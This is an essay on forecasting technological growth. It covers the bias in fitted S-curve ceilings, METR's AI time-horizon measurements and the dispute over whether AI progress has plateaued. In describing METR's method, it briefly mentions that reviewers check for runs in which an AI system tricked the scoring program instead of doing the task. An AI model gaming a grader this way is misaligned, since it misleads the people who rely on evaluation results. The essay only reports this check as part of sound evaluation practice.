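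As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when a watt of capacity cost 82 cents. With prices falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar, and they estimate about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is wide despite 33 yearly changes on record, partly because panel costs were far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raises the estimate of K.

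### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Unlike Moore's law and Wright's law, an S-curve has a ceiling, which forecasters must estimate. Data from before the inflection point provide very little evidence of where it is.

Early on, the logistic curve follows an exponential with the same growth constant. If f is the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached, then:

logistic value = exponential value · (1 − f)

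The curve lies 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at 50%. The gap that signals growth will end is therefore tiny for most of the time that a forecaster would want to see it.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table shows its growth with a ceiling of 1,000 and with a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | How far the lower curve lies below the higher |
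|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 | 99% |

The two curves differ by only 11% after seven years of data, even though one has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other. If each measurement is uncertain by 10%, a forecaster can hardly tell the curves apart.

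Forecasting is harder in practice because the growth rate is also unknown. A plain exponential that grows by 97% a year, instead of doubling, passes through both the starting point and the year-7 value of the curve with the low ceiling, and misses the points in between by less than 6%. So with slightly different growth rates, the same seven years of data fit both a technology that is about to level off at 1,000 and one that will never level off. Persistent shocks, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, make the two even harder to tell apart, since two or three poor years in a row look just like the start of a plateau.

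By year 10 the difference is obvious, but by then the curve with the low ceiling has reached its inflection point and its growth has visibly started to slow.

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker estimated the uncertainty in S-curve fits by making about 35,000 fits to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports the resulting rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same rule with 95% confidence, so the confidence level is best treated as approximate.

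Half of the S-curve means data up to the inflection point, so the rule doesn't help someone who wants to know in advance when growth will start to slow. It also assumes that the data follow a logistic curve, because Debecker and Modis generated their data from one.

### Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low

In Modis's experience, all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, and noisier data increase the bias, so forecasts from early data are too low more often than too high. His remedy was to fit the curve several times, weighting the data points differently each time, and to keep the answer with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics, correctly, that this was within the expected error. But his remedy is hard for anyone else to check because it depends on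 the forecaster's sense of what is reasonable.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Farmer and Lafond helped supervise, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias by simulating S-curves with a known ceiling, adding noise, cutting the data off at various points, and fitting a curve to what was left, 10,000 times for each cut-off. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and half of all estimates fell between 20% and 55% of it. The fits also put the inflection point about seven years ahead when it was ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

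Those results come from a fitting method designed for the kind of noise in the simulation. It expresses each value as a fraction of the assumed ceiling and converts it to log-odds, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. With the more common method, least squares on the raw numbers, the median estimate was closer, at about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. Two analysts who fitted curves to the same technology a few years apart could easily reach opposite conclusions without making any arithmetic mistakes.

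The estimated growth rate, by contrast, was about right at every stage. That makes sense, since every early data point contains information about the growth rate but hardly any about the ceiling.

Wagenvoort's correction uses this difference:

1. Fit an S-curve to the real data and note the growth rate, the noise and the (probably too low) ceiling.
2. Simulate many artificial S-curves with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, cut them off at various stages, and fit each one. This shows how far the estimates fall short at each stage.
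3. Find the stage at which the artificial fits put the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit does.
4. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the average shortfall at that stage, and fit the other constants again. If the artificial estimates averaged 40% of the true ceiling, an estimate of 4,000 becomes 10,000.

In simulations that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the corrected median was about right, and half of the estimates fell between 60% and 125% of the true value. The correction is a large improvement, but it depends on knowing what kind of noise the data contain, and it works less well as the noise increases. The main simulations used a noise level of 0.1, while the solar capacity record has a level of about 0.52. The record for electric cars has only 15 yearly points. Wagenvoort presents the results for both as demonstrations, not reliable forecasts.

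The corrected solar forecast has world capacity growing about 30% a year, from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030. A plain exponential would have given much the same answer, which suggests that over such a short period the correction mostly removes the error caused by fitting a ceiling too early.

Another part of the thesis, written with Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer, borrows information from other technologies. It draws on 120 historical records of adoption spanning centuries. The best single description was a slightly lopsided S-curve:

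dx/dt = k·x·(1 − (x/L)^β), with β ≈ 2/3

With β = 1, this is the ordinary logistic rule. With β = 2/3, the inflection point moves from 50% of the ceiling to about 46%, so the slowdown lasts a little longer than the take-off. Curves of this shape accounted for nearly 95% of the variation across the technologies, and in backtests the forecast ranges contained the actual values about as often as their stated confidence levels implied.

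This is the best available evidence that adoption curves have a common shape, but Wagenvoort required each record to cover a complete S-curve and removed the data from any later decline. The 120 records therefore describe only technologies that completed the curve, and a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often a promising technology stalls at 3% and never completes it.

Even with 120 precedents, the forecast range for a technology in mid-growth is very wide. Wagenvoort's median for solar power in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range is 13 trillion to 470 trillion, a factor of 36. For wind, the range is 4 trillion to 17 trillion.

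### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

All of this assumes that an S-curve is the right shape. The assumption is reasonable for adoption, because the number of possible users is finite, but it is harder to justify for performance.

Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) found that disk drive components improved along S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms concluded that an established component was close to its limit and moved to a newer one, while competitors kept getting much better performance out of the old one. Christensen argued that a forecast of maturity can cause the slowdown it predicts, because engineers stop working on a technology that their managers believe is finished, so a plateau in the data may reflect a company's decision about where to spend money.

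In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked for S-curves in fourteen technologies from four markets, including computer printers and monitors. Performance tended to stay the same for long periods and then jump, rather than follow a single S-curve, and the largest jumps tended to come after the longest waits. A new technology did not always start out worse than the old one, overtake it once and stay ahead. Some pairs crossed several times and others never did.

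Part of this may come from how performance is recorded. A chart of the best product on sale is always flat between launches, while Nagy and colleagues used yearly cost figures for whole industries, which smooth out individual launches. But the finding still makes it harder to fit S-curves to performance, because a few flat years in a stepwise record look the same as a ceiling. On Sood and Tellis's evidence, a long flat stretch is a poor reason to expect no further progress.

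### The solar plateau that kept moving

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes yearly projections in its *World Energy Outlook*. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, its main scenarios had the world adding roughly as much solar capacity each year as it had just added. Annual additions grew instead, and the next edition started from the new, higher figure and again projected a roughly level path. A chart of successive editions shows a series of nearly flat lines, each starting from a higher point on the steep curve of actual additions.

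If yearly additions stay level, total capacity grows in a straight line, as an S-curve does at its inflection point. In effect, the agency kept placing solar power's inflection point in the current year. World solar capacity was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010. By 2024, according to the figures Wagenvoort uses, it was more than forty times as large.

Wagenvoort suggests that the low bias in fitted ceilings helps to explain underestimates of this kind. It can be at most part of the explanation, because the IEA did not fit logistic curves. It used a model of the energy system, with assumptions about costs and about the policies that governments had adopted or announced. The agency has also said that its scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not predictions. Both points are fair, but investors and ministries used the scenarios as forecasts, and these were too low for years.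 If the method were merely uncertain, some should have been too high.

Extending the existing growth rate would have produced much better forecasts for solar power but very poor ones for nuclear power. Nuclear capacity grew quickly through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, then almost stopped after serious accidents, rising construction costs and a loss of political support. Modis holds that a fitted S-curve remains valid only while the same sorts of events keep happening as in the years it was fitted to. A forecaster could not have learned from the 1975 growth figures that nuclear power's rapid growth was about to end, or from the 2010 figures that solar power's growth would continue.

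## Whether AI progress has passed its inflection point

Forecasters face the same uncertainty about the best-known growth curve in AI, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure has no built-in maximum, and it rose from seconds in 2019 to days in 2026. Yet in February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that its fastest growth might already be over.

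### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, explains the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much.
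3. It gives each task to an AI system six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. It plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope gives the doubling time.

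The logistic curve in step 4 describes one system's results, and has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. Its formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

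On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are a weak point. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted an attempt as a failure after eight hours. Leaving out the failures can make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because it removes people who would have needed longer. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people was very small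 and biased, and that the tasks are contrived. For example, they involve no other people or AI systems, and very few penalize mistakes.

If every task took half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that grew with task length would change the shape of the curve, and METR has the fewest human timings for the longest tasks.

### The horizons and their doubling times

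The table gives rounded estimates for some leading systems. The estimates for GPT-3.5 through GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
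| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR's first suite of tasks, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the period and the suite:

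| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first suite | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the speed-up may come from the choice of tasks, since METR found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to it. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The 131-day and 89-day figures predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

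A larger problem is that METR was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Lee reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

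When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For several months, the chart therefore could not have shown a slowdown or an acceleration among the best systems. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that the new point had caused needless alarm, since it covered only software tasks and required only 50% success. He also noted that the system was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

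METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while performance on tasks requiring judgement lagged behind. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

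A rough calculation gives a similar pace. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. But the two results come from different suites, and the lengths of the longest new tasks are estimates too. The November figures are good evidence against a sharp halt in 2026, but weaker evidence about whether growth sped up or slowed slightly.

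### The case that growth is flattening

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for a slowdown. It fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

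Ge and colleagues also had an explanation for the slowdown. A large language model starts as a base model, which only predicts what text comes next. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have also trained models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models had stopped improving quickly because further scaling cost too much, and that reasoning, a young technology in its steep phase, then took over. They express the idea as a product:

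horizon = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training. In the fit to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecasts from this fit stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

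They also prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time. In a simplified version with three components, the product first grows at three times the rate of one component, because all three are rising. As each component passes its inflection point, the combined growth drops to about two times that rate, then one, then zero. On this view, an exponential forecast depends on people continuing to find new components, much as the airspeed record depended on the invention of the jet.

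The simplified version can't account for the speed-up of 2024 because its percentage growth rate always falls. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term adds almost nothing while r is small but increases the whole product as r grows.

Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the measured horizons. The last column gives its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical gap.

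| Curve | What the fitting method aimed for | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Smallest squared error in the horizon | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Best match to results on individual tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Smallest squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | Best match to results on individual tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
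| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Best match to results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has a much lower error than the others in the table, but it is the only one that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise that measure of error, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Most of their curves also have more adjustable constants than METR's two, and they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

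They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, but wrote that continued exponential growth was also plausible and that data alone could not rule out either. They said their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Why minutes and logarithms favour different curves

METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so predicting two minutes instead of one counts as much as predicting two hours instead of one. In minutes, the second error is 60 times as large, and squaring makes it count 3,600 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest systems.

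Two illustrative curves show the difference. The exponential doubles every seven months and reaches 100 minutes on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve has its inflection point on that date, a ceiling of 200 minutes and a growth constant of 0.009 per day. Neither is exactly the curve that METR or Ge and colleagues fitted, but both behave much like the fitted curves. The measured horizons come from the table above, except for GPT-5's, which is the 137 minutes from METR's first suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which comes from the review cited earlier.

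| System | Measured horizon | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 55 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 72 minutes | 57 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 122 minutes | 127 minutes |
| Mean squared error, in minutes | | 180 | 44 |
| Mean squared error, in doublings | | 0.3 | 65 |

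The logistic curve fits four times better than the exponential when error is measured in minutes, but the exponential fits about two hundred times better when it is measured in doublings, because the logistic curve misses GPT-2 by a factor of more than 100,000. That miss adds almost nothing to the error in minutes, since two seconds and zero seconds are almost the same number of minutes.

Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times it, so an error of five minutes on a multi-hour horizon is negligible. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the newest and least certain horizons.

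Using logarithms also has a drawback, because it gives GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5 over a question about what happened in 2025. Ge and colleagues are right that the horizons from late 2024 to November 2025 lie close to a straight line in minutes, as they would near an inflection point, but a short, noisy stretch of an exponential can also look straight.

METR gives two reasons for rejecting a logistic fit, and the second is stronger. The first is that it has seen no sign of slowing, but this would also be true early on a logistic curve. The second is that small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. This is correct, and it applies equally to the fit by Ge and colleagues, which is also subject to the usual bias towards a low ceiling.

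### Comparing the implied ceiling with later systems

An inflection point in the past implies a ceiling that can be checked against later systems. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date of 6 June 2025, with a horizon of 137 minutes on the first suite. If GPT-5 lies on the curve, the horizon at the inflection point was below 137 minutes. The ceiling is twice that level, so it is below 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours.

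Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling when Ge and colleagues dated their preprint, on 9 February 2026. Seven weeks earlier, METR, still using the first suite, had published an estimate of about five hours for the model's horizon, but the preprint's data ended with a system released the month before. Adding this estimate would not have been enough to reject the curve, because it was a single uncertain value only slightly above the ceiling.

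Later systems passed the ceiling by much more, though on a different suite. Time Horizon 1.1 gives GPT-5 about three hours instead of 137 minutes, which raises the highest possible ceiling to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twice that ceiling within days of the preprint's date, although the lower end of its confidence interval was still under six hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 40. The change of suite can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the June 2025 inflection point was wrong.

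Another check doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. A logistic curve's doubling time should be twice as long at the inflection point as it was at the start. The doubling time METR measured instead fell from seven months to about four.

The model with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to reject. Its forecast for early July 2026 was close to METR's seven-month trend, which gives about seven hours when extended from GPT-5 on the first suite. After that, each curve could at most double, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 28 hours. Adjusting for the later suite raises that limit to around 36 hours, though the likely ceiling is lower because the base curve should have been nearly flat by then. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours exceeds the limit, but not by enough to be decisive, because the November suite was different again.

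The forecast from the seven-month exponential was also too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR recalled that the trend had implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. She began to doubt that forecast a month later, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. According to the reported November figures, GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile about four months early.

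### Whether base models had levelled off

Ge and colleagues had no direct measurements of base models and inferred their progress from METR's time horizons. OpenAI later published a more direct record. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its internal figures for how well each base model predicts text.

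OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports these as log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A language model reads text in small chunks called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. A value of 0.99 means the model gave the right tokens a geometric average probability of about 37%.

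| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, 2026 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics, 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

The Microsoft figure comes from a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. In the rest of OpenAI's graph, he found little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, except for an improvement with the unusually large GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that gain must have come from something other than better text prediction, such as training in reasoning.

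This supports much of the argument by Ge and colleagues. OpenAI's base models leveled off for a time, and reasoning kept overall progress going. The plateau seems to have begun before November 2024, the date Ge and colleagues fitted.

But log-perplexity started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A single S-curve can't speed up again like this after its inflection point. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. A defender of the two-curve model could call this the new breakthrough that Ge and colleagues said continued growth would need. That would save their general account but not their forecast, because the account gives no way to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

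There are several reasons to be careful with the series:

- The test text is code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. A model could get better at code without improving as much at other text.
- OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model that was no better or worse per character would go from 0.91 to 1.00. The change could therefore have hidden real progress and exaggerated the plateau, though it would not explain the fall in 2026.
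- The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it but accepts that it is possible, and notes that the sample of held-out text is small.
- Nobody knows the lowest value that a perfect predictor could reach. As models approach it, the curve will flatten even if they keep becoming more useful. OpenAI expects small gains near the floor to bring large gains in ability.

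OpenAI points out that reasoning in writing doesn't lower log-perplexity, so the series can't show whether reasoning has passed its inflection point. The series also covers only one company, apart from a single result from Microsoft. Still, the fall in 2026 would be hard to explain if base models had been close to a ceiling.

### How long a trend is likely to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the fit by Ge and colleagues as his main example of a false plateau. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that it doesn't have to flatten at the moment someone analyses it. His other examples include birth rate projections in which the United Nations repeatedly forecast that a steady decline was about to level off.

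Alexander is right about what happened next, but he describes the curve as the team's prediction of the likely path, and they claimed less than that. He also chose forecasts that expected a trend to end sooner than it did. Forecasts that expected a trend to end later than it did, such as those for nuclear power in the 1970s, would support the opposite lesson.

He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For someone who doesn't understand the drivers, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has had seven years of growth, and the median forecast is seven more. He puts the chance of the growth ending within two years at 22%.

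The arithmetic is correct if we are at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose a trend has lasted t years. It will last at least s more only if we are no further than t/(t + s) of the way through it, and for a random moment the probability of that is t/(t + s). So:

chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median is seven more years, as Alexander says, but the mean is infinite, so "on average" is misleading.

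The choice of starting date has a large effect on the result:

| When the trend began | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when METR's doubling time shortened | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's rule counts from the last time a trend changed shape. METR's trend changed in 2024, when the doubling time fell well below seven months, so the last row is better suited to anyone extending that fast trend. The 22% applies better to the question of whether AI will keep improving quickly in some form than to whether the horizon will keep doubling every four months. An "end" under this rule could also be a further acceleration.

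Alexander's estimate also depends on the probability distribution. He assumes a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible, and admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. Under this distribution, a trend that has lasted t years has a 1 − (t/(t + s))^α chance of ending within the next s years, and his 22% requires α = 1. With α = 2, which makes long-lived trends rarer, the chance of ending within two years is 40% and the median remaining lifetime falls from seven years to about three. With α = ½, the chance is 12% and the median is 21 years. Choosing α requires knowing how long similar trends usually last, which a forecaster in true ignorance doesn't know.

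The rule's assumption that a trend is observed at a random moment is also doubtful. Once a trend has become famous or expensive, people start asking whether it will end, and that may happen late in its life. In April 1939 the speed record for propeller aircraft had been rising for 33 years, so the rule would have given about a 6% chance that it would stop rising within two years. The record barely rose over the next 78 years. One case can't refute a probability, but this one illustrates why knowing the physics of propeller tips was more useful than knowing the trend's age.

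*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 results, attributes the recent pace of AI progress to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. It predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by raising the whole budget by 9%. If it takes half, the same increase requires a budget 5.5 times as large. This argument gives a cause and a rough date for the slowdown, which a fitted curve can't do. AI that speeds up AI research could instead raise the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that possibility at one company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The reported November figures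 show no drop yet, so the main test of the spending argument will come in 2027.

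## What success at narrow tasks says about general ability

Anyone who extends METR's curve to predict a date for general capability assumes that success on METR's mostly technical tasks carries over to other work. Critics of AI have disputed that assumption since the 1960s. Their arguments fitted the machines of the time well, and although they fit today's general models less well, parts of them still hold.

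### The first-step fallacy

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that some machines could already think, learn and create. He expected that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that optimism based on early successes rested on a "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and explained it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Calling an early success a first step assumes that there is a last step and that more of the same will reach it. Dreyfus compared this to thinking that climbing a hill assures you of reaching the sky.

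Simon's predicted date for a computer chess champion was thirty years too early, since Deep Blue won in 1997. But Dreyfus was also wrong about chess. In the 1960s he doubted that clever search on newer, faster machines could produce a champion, and IBM used that method to build one. Early chess programs turned out to be a first step towards championship chess, but they brought computers hardly any closer to translating Russian.

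Early success at a narrow task is therefore no reason for either optimism or pessimism about further progress. A forecaster has to find out whether the remaining obstacles are of the same kind as those already overcome. In chess they largely were, because machines played better when they searched more positions, but in translation, faster search did little for programs that lacked knowledge of the world.

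### Performance and competence

People routinely judge one another's wider abilities from a single task. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Rodney Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance, how well someone does a given task, from competence, the wider ability that an observer infers from it. His example is a stranger who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. It is safe to assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and that it isn't food. The inference works for people because someone who can describe the photograph usually knows these other things too. An image-labelling program of 2017 could write the same caption without having any of this related knowledge.

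Two years earlier, Brooks (2015), a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, made a related point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He borrowed Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words such as "think" and "intelligence", which have many meanings. A machine can have some of the abilities such a word covers without the others, and using one word for all of them hides the difference.

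Benchmark scores are easy to mistake for measures of general cognitive ability, which most benchmark designers did not intend them to be. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of AI testing, describes benchmarks as tools that researchers historically designed to show how useful a model was in some practical application.

Brooks was still sceptical in early 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as writing that AI was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, or of replacing scientists or the world's drivers. The prediction about drivers has held, since driverless taxis still run only in cities their operators have prepared. But these predictions are about jobs, and a machine can become quite competent before it replaces anyone.

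### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a more exact version of the objection. Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that skill at a task reveals little about general ability until we know how the system acquired it. Developers can build in knowledge of the task (which he calls "priors") or give the system huge amounts of practice ("experience"). With unlimited amounts of either, they can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but generalises to almost nothing else.

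"On the Measure of Intelligence" by François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it starts with, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one will end up better at tasks it was not prepared for.

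The champion programs at chess and Go fit this account closely. Deep Blue's skill came mostly from priors. IBM's engineers built special chips that searched some 200 million positions a second and worked with grandmasters on the rules for judging those positions. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, got its skill from experience. Starting with only the rules, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and became stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That is about ninety times as many games as a person would play in thirty years at five games a day.

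DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method. The method was general, but DeepMind gave it the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess.

Go programs also turned out to be less competent at Go than their results suggested. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games. He used a slow encircling manoeuvre that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses. A human player as strong as the program would have seen the threat.

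In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet's definition also poses a practical difficulty for forecasters, because an employer who wants a contract checked doesn't care whether the system learned efficiently. If developers can afford to add skills for one task after another, the result may do most intellectual work without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. How much that matters depends on the cost of each new skill and how much of it carries over to the next task.

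### One model, many tasks

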